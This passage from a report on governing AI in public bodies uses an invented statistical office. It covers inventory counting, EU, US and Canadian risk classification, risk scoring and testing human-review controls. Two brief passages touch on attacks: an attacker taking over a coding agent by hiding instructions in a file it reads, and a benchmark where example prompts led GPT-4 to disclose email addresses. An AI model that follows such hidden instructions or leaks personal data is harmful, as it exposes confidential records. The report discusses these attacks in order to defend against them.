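No search finds everything, but comparing two separate searches can give an idea of how much both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake, and statistical offices use it to estimate how many people a census missed.

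Suppose a large ministry surveys its staff and finds 60 AI uses. Meanwhile its security team goes through the network logs, asks each department what the connections were for, and arrives at 45 uses. Thirty are on both lists. The survey therefore caught 30 of the 45 uses in the logs, or two thirds. If it also caught two thirds of all the uses in the ministry, then the 60 it found are two thirds of the total, and the total is 90:

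estimated total = uses in survey × uses in logs / uses in both = 60 × 45 / 30 = 90

The ministry has seen 60 + 45 − 30 = 75 different uses, so about 15 remain to be found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from the high seventies to just over 100.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, which means that a use found in the logs is as likely as any other to turn up in the survey. This is rarely quite true, because both searches tend to find an approved tool that half the ministry uses and to miss one that a single person opens twice a year. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the searches were independent, which makes the estimate too low.

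The error can be large. Suppose that the ministry really has 125 uses, 50 conspicuous and 75 obscure, and that the searches are independent within each group.

| Group | True number | In survey | In logs | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 45 | 30 | 27 | 45 × 30 / 27 = 50 |
| Obscure | 75 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 15 × 15 / 3 = 75 |
| All uses together | 125 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 60 × 45 / 30 = 90 |

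The bottom row has the same counts as before, so the ministry would still estimate 90, which is 35 too few. Estimating each group separately and adding the results would give the right answer, but in practice the ministry would have to guess at the groups, for example by separating approved tools from unapproved ones. The estimate for the obscure group is also unreliable because it depends on only three matches. With two matches it would be about 112, and with four it would be 56.

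The method overestimates the number of systems when each search tends to find what the other misses. If department heads report mostly models on the ministry's own servers, and the logs show only outside connections, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Careless matching also raises the estimate. The same system may appear as "the translation tool" in the survey and as a web address in the logs, and if nobody makes the connection, the overlap will be undercounted.

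The two teams should not share their results until both have finished. A security team that has seen the survey will look for the tools in it and find them, and the ministry will conclude that its list is nearly complete. A third list, such as purchase orders, helps to show whether two of the lists depend on each other. But adding lists will not account for uses that none of them could catch, such as an assistant on a private phone, so the ministry's estimate of 90 is more likely to be too low than too high.

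### The count in EU institutions

In 2025 the EDPS, which supervises about 80 EU institutions, agencies and other bodies, tried to find out what AI they had. Its secretary general wrote to ask them for a voluntary "informal and high-level mapping" of prohibited practices and high-risk systems (EDPS presentation, 2025). AI Act correspondents, the staff members each institution had appointed to exchange advice on complying with the Act, helped with the answers.

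The mapping found more than one hundred systems in use or under development, according to the EDPS. In an article published by the European Court of Auditors (2026), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, put the number at around 186, including planned systems. That is a little over two per institution, whereas the IRS alone listed 126 uses. The EU and IRS figures are not strictly comparable, because many EU agencies are small and one system can have several uses. The EU figure is almost certainly too low, because the correspondents could report only what they knew about, and the EDPS describes staff using chatbots without authorisation.

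The mix of systems is probably more informative than the total. Most institutions use AI that others developed, usually off-the-shelf products, so suppliers hold most of the facts an inventory needs. Generative AI was the most common kind overall, but the EDPS found that other types of machine learning dominated among the systems that might be high-risk. These were concentrated in recruitment and in policing, borders and justice. An institution that looks only for chatbots would therefore miss many of them, including a recruitment tool like our office's.

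Before the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the EDPS also asked the institutions to check whether they were doing anything the Act prohibits, to stop immediately if so, and to report back. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament that no institution had reported a prohibited practice, and he was pleased with the result. The result is reassuring only for institutions that searched for their AI systems before answering, because an institution that had never looked would also report no prohibited practices.

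The EDPS published the results in December 2025. By March 2026, institutions were telling it that they were exploring AI agents, which it expects to appear soon and to affect its supervision. A one-off count of AI systems soon goes out of date, but the EDPS also wanted to encourage institutions to start their own inventories early, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*. If many of them did so and maintained those inventories, the exercise was more useful than the count alone.

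### Public registers and internal inventories

Much of the research on government AI relies on public registers, because outsiders can read them. A public register is the part of an organisation's or government's inventory that it publishes, so a gap in it does not show that the organisation has lost track of its AI. Of the 126 active uses in the IRS inventory, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt from publication as research and development. The public could see fewer than half, but the IRS's governance team could look up all 126. The tools for criminal cases were missing from the inventory itself, so publishing more of it would not have revealed them.

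*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the largest comparison of public registers. It compares 8,368 records from national registers and international catalogues, covering 72 countries, on 23 kinds of information. Most registers had fields for a basic description of each system, but few had fields for its risks, its legal basis, any outside evaluation or how somebody could appeal against its output. In registers with longer forms, many fields were often blank.

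Das and Guha distinguish between information missing from a register because nobody requested it and information that was requested but not provided. Our office can use this distinction to repair its inventory. If no record includes a model version, the form probably has no field for it, and somebody should add one. If the field exists but is empty in half the records, somebody has to ask the owners.

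They also found that when a national register and an international catalogue covered the same country, only some systems appeared in both. Putting that overlap into the capture-recapture formula would give a nearly meaningless estimate of how much AI the country's government has, because the method requires both lists to cover the same population of systems. A national register may be limited to federal departments, for instance, while an international catalogue also includes projects run by cities. Das and Guha treat each record as the product of a particular collection process and warn against reading the totals as a measure of how much AI governments use.

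Canada's federal register, first released in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all the entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries include each system's purpose, main users, status, data sources, developer and supplier. They contain little about how staff use their judgement on the output, what training they need or how they deal with uncertain results. Das and colleagues argue that these omissions make AI look like a reliable tool when it is often part of a decision that people should be able to contest.

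The criticism is fair for a register meant to let the public hold the government to account, but other gaps matter more for finding and controlling systems. The fields Das and colleagues list do not include a named owner or a model version, so a reader could not use them to find every system that runs on a given model. Departments may well keep this information internally. The study compared the entries with a theory of public decision-making and did not check them against the systems departments run, so it cannot show how many systems are missing from the register.

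Australia's information commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, said in August 2026 that only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making had disclosed its use as the Freedom of Information Act requires (MLex, *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use*, 2026). Automated decision-making includes programs that are not AI, such as one that applies fixed rules to a benefit claim. Some of the other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency authorised to automate decisions may not be doing so. The figures also don't show whether the rest knew what they were running and failed to publish it, or did not know.

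From 10 December 2026, bodies covered by Australia's Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what personal information they use in automated decision-making and which kinds of decisions their automated systems make or substantially influence. An agency with a good inventory can copy most of this information from it, but one without an inventory will have to find its systems first or publish a vague statement.

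## How is the risk of each system assessed and classified?

Once an organisation has listed its AI uses, it has to work out which legal class each one belongs to, because the class determines its duties. It also has to assess what could go wrong with each use, how likely that is and how bad it would be. People often confuse the two tasks and assume that a system outside the strictest legal class must be safe.

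A lawyer can classify most systems by comparing their purpose with a list. To assess the risk, somebody has to find out how the system works in the office that uses it, including which files it can open and who checks its output. An organisation that only classifies its systems can spend months documenting a fairly harmless tool while nobody looks at a dangerous one, but classification is still necessary because an organisation may otherwise break the law without noticing.

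### The EU test

The EU AI Act bans some practices. Any other system is high-risk if it meets either of two conditions in Article 6. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarises these conditions in its notice *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

One condition covers products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to check the product. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. A part that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would be dangerous. Statistical offices will rarely need to consider this condition.

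Annex III of the EU AI Act lists particular high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and borders, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is not high-risk under the annex unless its particular use is listed.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. The Commission opened them for comment on 19 May and planned to close the consultation on 23 June, according to a note by the law firm William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, later gave the closing date as 23 July. The guidelines are still a draft, so the details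 may change.

Under the draft, a system's risk class depends on the provider's intended purpose for it. The provider has to settle this before selling the system or putting it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for oversight to exempt them.

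A system on the list can still avoid high-risk classification under one of four exemptions in Article 6(3). Each exemption requires that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission wants providers to read the exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights.

| Exemption | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
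| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications, or labelling some as more useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing the report's conclusion with a different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
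| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefit claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as people's performance at work, health or reliability. In the Commission's example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could qualify under the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission treats AI agents or other components that work together towards a listed purpose as one system.

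The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must document the system's purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which exemption it relies on and why the system does no profiling, and it must register the system in an EU database. Because an exemption avoids the heavier duties, the provider has an incentive to interpret the exemptions broadly. An authority can overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying a system to get around the rules.

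The Commission encourages organisations that buy AI to check the database. In 2026 the European Union kept the registration duty but shortened the entries, so suppliers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption. Buyers will therefore have to ask suppliers for those reasons, preferably before signing the contract.

None of these steps involves estimating risk. A system that meets one of the four conditions is no longer classed as high-risk, even though some risks might remain, and the European Commission notes that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of how risky it is. The list reflects lawmakers' judgement about which purposes tend to be dangerous. This is a reasonable way to write a law for millions of systems, but it cannot account for what a particular office has connected a system to.

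### The new deadlines

The European Parliament passed the amendment to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, the Council passed it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The amendment delays the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They have since published one standard, on quality management for AI providers. The risk management standard was still in development when Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), named it as a future basis for its own guidance,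 alongside an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. Organisations that want to start now have to use a method from another source.

A high-risk system already on the market before the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same unchanged model are also exempt. But if a system is intended for public authorities, both the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

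If our invented statistical office already uses its recruitment tool, it may therefore have until 2030 before the high-risk duties apply. Planning on this would be risky, because suppliers update web services often and one significant design change would bring the deadline forward. The office would also gain little from using an untested hiring tool until then, since it will have to meet the duties eventually.

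### The US and Canadian tests

In the US, OMB's memorandum classifies an agency's AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets (including information the government has marked as sensitive), and access to things such as housing and jobs. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, though an agency can record in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition.

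The term "principal basis" is hard to interpret. Suppose our office belonged to the US government. If its recruitment tool rejected applicants automatically, the tool's output would clearly be the principal basis for the rejections. If the tool only scored each application and a recruiter read them all, the office could argue that the recruiter's judgement was the principal basis. The federal personnel agency's advice of August 2026 supports this reading.

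An office can check the argument that its recruiters, not the score, determine who gets an interview. If recruiters interview the ten highest-scoring applicants in every round, the score determines who gets an interview, whatever the written procedure says. The office could also withhold the scores in a few rounds and see whether recruiters still choose mostly the highest scorers. If they choose mostly other applicants, the scores had been driving the decisions. The EU test avoids this problem because whether a purpose is on the list doesn't depend on how much weight people give the output. As a result, tools that recruiters barely look at are also classed as high-risk.

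Canada sorts systems into levels, while the EU and the US each have a single strict class. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they put a system that makes or supports administrative decisions into production. Some questions add points for risk, such as when the people affected are vulnerable or the effects of a decision are hard to reverse. Others award points for safeguards, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias.

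The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the level.

| Level | Score | Expected impact of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible |

The duties grow with the level. At Levels III and IV, for instance, a person has to make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the system's risk score falls by 15%. This would move a system with a score of 58% from Level III to Level II and remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

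The discount is meant to reward departments for adding safeguards, but they earn it by answering questions about them, so a department that has written a good procedure and never followed it could get the same discount as one that follows it every day. The scoring also makes the result look more exact than it is, because somebody chose how many points each answer is worth. A system at 51% is not noticeably more dangerous than one at 50%.

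### The office's four AI uses

The table gives the probable result for each of our office's AI uses, supposing that the office belonged to each government in turn.

| AI use | EU | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation model | Not high-risk | Not high-impact | Outside the directive |
| Recruitment tool | High-risk | Depends on the weight recruiters give it | Probably covered; level depends on the answers |
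| Chat assistant | Not high-risk | Not high-impact | Outside the directive |
| Coding agent | Not high-risk | Probably not high-impact | Outside the directive |

The occupation model is used to produce statistics, which is not a use on the Annex III list, and nobody makes a decision about the woman at the bakery because of her occupation code. The model's work resembles the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, but the office needs no exemption and has nothing to register because this use is not listed. If an employment agency used the same model to decide which jobseekers qualify for a benefit, that purpose might put it in the high-risk class.

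The recruitment tool is high-risk in the EU because it evaluates job applicants, a use covered by Annex III. The evaluation is also profiling, so the supplier cannot use an exemption, even if recruiters read every application.

The chat assistant stays outside the EU's high-risk class as long as staff use it for general drafting. If a manager starts asking it to rank job applications and the office adopts this as its practice, the office has given a general tool a high-risk purpose and may have to take over the provider's duties. The original supplier would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but EU law exempts suppliers that have clearly specified that their system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The office could then owe full technical documentation for a model it knows almost nothing about. It should tell staff plainly not to use the assistant for hiring,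 and read the supplier's terms.

The coding agent writes and edits programs, which is not on the Annex III list. Most officials would probably read the American definition as being about decisions on people and exclude the agent, although a lawyer could argue that its edits are actions affecting strategic assets because the programs process sensitive records. If officials do exclude it, none of the three tests imposes special duties for the agent, even though it can alter the published inflation rate.

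### Assessing the risk itself

Risk assessment has a standard procedure, and it is older than the AI rules. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) adapts the international standard ISO 31000 for the EU's own institutions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Identify what could go wrong, and where the risk comes from.
2. Analyse how likely each event is and how much harm it would do.
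3. Evaluate the result against the level of risk the organisation is prepared to accept.
4. Treat the unacceptable risks by avoiding them, reducing them or transferring them to somebody else.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if not, go back and treat it further.

The guidance concentrates on identifying and treating risks. It leaves estimates of likelihood and harm to each institution because they depend too much on the circumstances. It also covers only data protection, so an institution that followed only this guidance would consider a leak of survey records but not a wrong inflation rate, which harms nobody's personal data. A statistical office has to use its own quality rules to cover risks to its statistics.

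For the second step, the EDPS gives the usual formula, in which risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. Organisations often rate both on a scale from 1 to 4 and multiply the ratings. Suppose our office uses these scales:

| Rating | How often | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 100 years | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 to 100 years | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | Once in 1 to 10 years | €100,000 to €1 million |
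| 4 | More than once a year | Over €1 million |

The organisation's security officer and the owners of the four AI uses then spend an afternoon agreeing on rough estimates of the cost and frequency of each use's worst plausible failure. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The expected annual loss is the cost of one failure divided by the average number of years between failures.

| AI use and failure | How often | Cost each time | Score | Expected loss per year |
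|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation model: an update miscodes a group of jobs | Once in 4 years (3) | €24,000 (2) | 6 | €6,000 |
| Recruitment tool: it wrongly rejects a whole group of applicants | Once in 5 years (3) | €150,000 (3) | 9 | €30,000 |
| Chat assistant: confidential records leak through the supplier | Once in 15 years (2) | €900,000 (3) | 6 | €60,000 |
| Coding agent: a bad or malicious edit corrupts a major figure or copies out records | Once in 20 years (2) | €5 million (4) | 8 | €250,000 |

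The occupation model and the chat assistant both score 6, although the chat assistant's expected loss is ten times as large. The recruitment tool also scores higher than the coding agent, whose expected loss is more than eight times as large. An office that dealt with the systems in order of score would therefore start with the wrong one.

Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are only ranks. Each step up these scales means roughly ten times the likelihood or cost, but a 4 counts for only a third more than a 3 in the multiplication. The bands are also wide, so two risks with the same ratings can differ almost a hundredfold in expected cost if one is near the top of both bands and the other is near the bottom.

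The EDPS also has a table that assigns each combination of likelihood and severity a level from low to very high, and it works better than the formula. Multiplying the ratings gives 4 both for an unlikely disaster (1 × 4) and for a somewhat likelier event with limited harm (2 × 2). The table rates the disaster very high and the other event medium. But our office's occupation model and chat assistant would still both be rated high. Every risk in the worst severity column is very high, so an office cannot use the table to decide which of two possible disasters to work on first.

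It is better to write the estimates next to the score and sort by them. They may be badly wrong, but anyone can see and dispute them. The office can also test whether an error would matter. In our example, the coding agent would still come first even if its failures were four times rarer than the security officer thought. If two risks are close, their order hardly matters.

The weakness of expected loss is that it counts only what the office can put a price on. The €150,000 figure for the recruitment tool covers repeating the hiring round and settling complaints, but not the lost chances of applicants who never find out that the tool wrongly rejected them.

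For harms like these, a method that avoids a single total may be fairer. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes one that Alessandro Mantelero wrote for researchers who apply for EU funding. The assessor rates the risk to each fundamental right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating combines the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of putting the harm right. Nobody converts the ratings to numbers or averages them. Keeping them separate makes sense for the recruitment tool, because protecting applicants' privacy doesn't help an applicant who suffers discrimination. But separate ratings don't help the office choose between fixing the recruitment tool and the coding agent, so the office needs both methods.

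Mantelero's note is advice, not official EU guidance, but public bodies will need something like it because the AI Act will require them to assess the effect of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. In 2026 the European Union decided that they may reuse relevant parts of the assessment they already do under data protection law. This saves work, but Rijo reports that Mantelero found those assessments pay limited attention in practice to rights other than data protection. An office that copies most of its answers from them will probably overlook those rights again.

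The office could simply take away the coding agent's write access, so that the agent proposes each change and a programmer has to approve it. If this makes a serious failure a fifth as likely, the expected loss falls from €250,000 to €50,000 a year, a saving far greater than the cost of the programmer's time. The remaining risk is higher than the recruitment tool's, so somebody senior enough to answer for a corrupted inflation rate should decide whether to accept it or restrict the agent further. The OMB wants the heads of US agencies to be able to delegate such decisions to suitable officials. The EDPS expects an EU institution that cannot reduce a risk by reasonable means to look for a different solution and to consult the EDPS before proceeding.

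### When the riskiest systems are in the lightest class

Our office's two largest expected losses come from the chat assistant and the coding agent, which all three legal tests would probably not flag. The tests depend mainly on a system's purpose, but these two are dangerous because of what they can access. Staff use the chat assistant to draft letters, which is a harmless purpose, but some of them handle confidential records. The coding agent can change programs that read those records, so whoever controls it may be able to copy the records out or change a figure before publication. An attacker could gain control by hiding instructions in a file the agent reads.

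A defender of the legal tests would reply that they don't need to cover this because other rules already do. Confidentiality law applies to every tool in the office, and data protection law requires security for personal data whatever class the AI belongs to. The OMB explicitly leaves more general federal policies in force alongside its memorandum and tells agencies to update their security approval and monitoring of information systems for AI where necessary. The EDPS wants institutions to consider the risk of personal data leaking through connections between programs. Repeating all this in the AI rules would make organisations fill in a second set of forms about the same danger.

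The reply is right about the law. An AI use outside the high-risk class must still meet every other rule that applies to it, and classifying the coding agent as high-risk would mostly subject the office to duties designed for decisions about people.

But general rules protect the office only if somebody applies them to the agent, and several things could prevent that. The security team may have approved the agent as an ordinary programming tool, before the programmers gave it write access. The programmers may have let it work under their own accounts, so the access records show only a person the office trusts. Existing security reviews are often designed for programs that do the same thing every day, whereas an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. And if the office's AI form ends when someone ticks "not high-risk", the people filling it in never reach a question about access.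 Statistics Canada's 2024 draft scheme had a similar gap for purchased software.

The office can close the gap without waiting for a new law. Its inventory already has a field for access rights, so it can require a security review for any AI use that can read confidential records or change a production program, whatever its legal class. This rule would cover the chat assistant, the coding agent and the occupation model. The review of the occupation model should be short, because the model runs without an internet connection and cannot change a published figure. The other two reviews will take longer, and the office should start with the coding agent.

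## How are controls documented, and how can anyone tell that they work?

Our invented statistical office hopes that having a programmer approve every change its coding agent proposes will cut the expected loss from €250,000 to €50,000 a year. The estimate assumes that programmers read the changes. If they approve them unread, the office keeps most of the old risk, while anyone reading its files would think it had solved the problem. To find out whether the control works, somebody has to describe it in enough detail for it to be tested, and then run the test.

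### What a control record contains

A usable record describes the failure the control addresses, who does what and when, what evidence this leaves, how the office tests the control, and what happens if the control fails. The table compares a vague record for the occupation model with a complete one.

| Field | Vague record | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Errors by the AI | The model proposes a wrong code and scores it below 0.80 |
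| Action | Human oversight is in place | A clerk reads the whole questionnaire, then confirms or changes the code |
| Who | Staff | The coding clerks; Tomas Vig watches the queue |
| When | As needed | Before the editing program runs each month |
| Evidence | Blank | For every answer, the software saves the model's code and score, the clerk's code and name, and the time |
| Test | Blank | Each month, a statistician from another survey draws 60 low-scoring answers at random and looks for a completed review |
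| If it fails | Blank | Unreviewed answers stay out of the estimates; if the sample contains any, Ines Brandt has the whole month checked |

An auditor could find nothing that contradicts the vague record. The complete record lets anyone identify a failure, such as an answer that scored 0.71 and has no clerk's name beside it.

Evidence is more reliable if the software saves it as the clerk works, because a clerk who has to keep a separate log may fill it in from memory at the end of the week. The tester should be someone who has nothing to lose from a bad result, which rules out both the clerks and their manager.

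The record covers only answers that score below 0.80. Wrong codes with high scores need a separate control. In our office, that control is the recoding test, which found 5.8% disagreement in October.

### Good design and actual operation

A control is well designed if following it as written would deal with the failure it is meant for. It operates if people do follow it. Design and operation need different tests, because staff can diligently follow a badly designed control without preventing the failure, or leave a well-designed one undone while they are away.

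The office can test the design on answers whose correct codes it already knows. Suppose the model codes 10,000 answers a month and sends 2,000 of them to clerks, and 600 of those have the wrong code. Of the 8,000 it accepts automatically, 464 (5.8%) are also wrong. The clerks see 600 of the 1,064 wrong codes, or 56%, so even if they never made a mistake, 44% of the errors would get past this control. The office could raise the threshold above 0.80, but then the clerks would have more to read.

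A design test should include difficult cases. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from a company that audits AI systems, describes a public benchmark that placed email addresses in the context of an old version of GPT-4 and measured how often the model disclosed them. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% when it contained one and 84% when it contained three. If our office tested its chat assistant only with polite, direct requests, it might wrongly conclude that the assistant does not disclose personal data.

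To test operation, the office looks at what people did. Say the statistician draws 60 of last month's 2,000 low-scoring answers and finds that a clerk reviewed every one. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the clerks reviewed all 2,000. If they had skipped a share *p* of them, the chance of drawing 60 reviewed answers would be:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^60

With *p* at 5%, the chance is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So if the clerks were skipping one answer in 20, the statistician would still get a clean sample about once in 22 tries. Setting the chance at exactly 5% gives the usual upper limit at 95% confidence:

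p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The clean sample is therefore compatible with almost 100 unreviewed answers a month. For a clean sample, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so the office would need about 300 clean cases to bring it down to 1%. If one of the 60 cases turned out to be unreviewed, the limit would rise to nearly 8%. The limit depends much more on the number of cases sampled than on their share of the total, so 60 cases out of 200,000 would give almost the same limit as 60 out of 2,000.

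The statistician has to draw the sample from the model's output rather than the clerks' review log, because the log contains only answers that somebody reviewed and so can't reveal any that were missed. An annual sample can also miss a short lapse. Suppose the clerks reviewed nothing during one week in August, and an auditor who comes once a year draws 60 cases from the whole year. If the answers arrive evenly, there is a 31% chance that none of the 60 comes from that week. Taking at least one case from every week would expose the gap.

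Whether a 5% limit is good enough depends on how much damage one failure can do. A few dozen unreviewed occupation codes will barely change an employment figure, but a single unreviewed edit by the coding agent could corrupt the inflation rate. The office should therefore configure its software to reject any change by the agent that lacks a programmer's approval. A tester can then try to submit an unapproved change, which is more informative than checking a sample of old approvals. The software still can't verify that the programmer read the change before approving it.

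### Complete records of a review that doesn't work

Even if the clerks review all 2,000 low-scoring answers and the software logs a name and time for each, they may leave many errors in place. A clerk who sees the model's suggestion first may look for reasons to agree with it, particularly late in the day with 200 answers to go. The log may show signs of this, such as 50 approvals in two minutes or no code changes by one clerk since spring.

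Planting errors gives a better measure. Over a month, the statistician adds 50 answers with wrong codes to the queue, marked in a hidden field so that they never reach the published figures. If the clerks correct 40 of them, they catch about 80% of errors, although with only 50 cases the true figure could be between 67% and 89%. At 80%, they would correct 480 of the 600 real errors in the queue, which is 45% of all the model's errors, even though the log shows that they completed every review that month.

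The rule that selects answers for review can fail as well. UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, much as our office does. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested such a rule on a task much like occupation coding. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight reasonable set-ups, which differed, for example, in the instructions and in whether the model reasoned before it answered. In each set-up, the model's answers matched those of human coders on about 70% of the questions.

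Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up and flagged every answer with a score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The lowest share came from a set-up in which the model was told to reason step by step. Nearly all its answers scored close to 1, including those that disagreed with the human coders, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). A likely reason is that the program read the score at a point in the text before the model had given its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer.

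These numbers come from one old model and one way of extracting scores, with no human reviewers, so they don't measure how often such rules break. But an office could easily make the same mistake when somebody improves a prompt. Its records would still show clerks reviewing every answer sent to them, even though far fewer were being sent. Our office should therefore track the share of answers that goes to clerks. If it drops from 20% to 1% in a month, someone should find out why before treating the drop as time saved.

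Yorke's results count against replacing reviewers with agreement between several runs or prompts. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same topic and the human coders gave a different one. The human coders are not always right either. One question, about a women's refuge in financial trouble, could reasonably go under crime or social welfare. Still, eight versions of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

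Yorke also lost some of the evidence. The experiment originally had 17 set-ups, but the raw outputs disappeared when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable labels and scores survived for only eight. An office should record where it keeps its test results and for how long.

### The practices required of US agencies

The memorandum on federal use of AI from OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document seven minimum practices for their high-impact uses. If our office were a US agency and its recruitment tool were high-impact, it would need evidence like this:

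| Practice | Requirement | Operating evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and plans to reduce risks | Dated results for the version in use, on past applications, with error rates for each group of applicants |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, effects on rights, costs, an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | The reviewer's objections, the changes that followed, and a signature dated after both |
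| Monitoring | Continuing tests and periodic human review | Each month's results, and what somebody did about the bad ones |
| Training | Periodic training and assessment, specific to the system | Recruiters' success at spotting planted errors in the tool's scores |
| Human oversight and fail-safe | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm | A log of the scores that recruiters overrode, and the date they last completed a hiring round without the tool |
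| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | How many rejected applicants learned that they could appeal, how many did, how long they waited and how many decisions changed |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | The comments, and what the office changed because of them |

Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. If nobody has appealed, the tool may be treating everyone fairly, or applicants may not know that software scored them, so the office should count the people it told about appeals as well as the appeals. A log with no overrides is equally ambiguous, and planting errors can help show whether reviewers would catch them.

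The independent review is probably the most useful of these requirements. The reviewer must work in the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments before signing, so they can't later claim they weren't told about a problem the reviewer raised. The review is still less independent than an outside audit, because the reviewer may have the same boss as the developers.

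Agencies often can't inspect the code or data of a product they buy. OMB still requires them to test it, either by querying the service and observing its output or by sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back. Querying the service gives better evidence, because the vendor isn't running the test of its own product.

OMB exempts a small, temporary pilot from the practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply them where practicable. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and must normally publish a summary. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could carry out all seven practices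 on a mediocre system and decide to accept the risk.

### What UK and EU documents ask for

European authorities leave similar choices to the organisations they regulate. For the other half of the study, Yorke analysed 37 documents on how public bodies should check and account for AI, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. They included the AI Act, government guidance and audit manuals. Yorke treated all of them as current in late October 2026, except for an older version of the European Commission's guidance for its own staff. Yorke used AI tools to help sort passages by subject, such as who decides, who runs the checks and who answers for the results, and then checked every entry against the original.

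Under both groups of documents, organisations should test AI before use, monitor it, test it again after changes and have people review its output where the stakes are high. The documents mostly let organisations choose the measure and the pass mark. One UK framework gives an example in which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to define suitable metrics and thresholds in advance, and for most uses listed in Annex III the provider also assesses its own system.

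The documents are vaguer about whether a system gives the same answer twice. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires consistent performance, but neither sets a limit on variation. In Yorke's experiment, 5.4% of the questions were assigned a different topic at least once in five identical runs. Across the eight set-ups, 24.3% were assigned more than one topic, although the set-ups were almost equally accurate.

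The relevant passages also don't cover what happens when a tester leaves out difficult cases. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the standard set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answers had changed. A supplier could do the same and truthfully report the higher number, so a buyer should ask which cases the supplier excluded.

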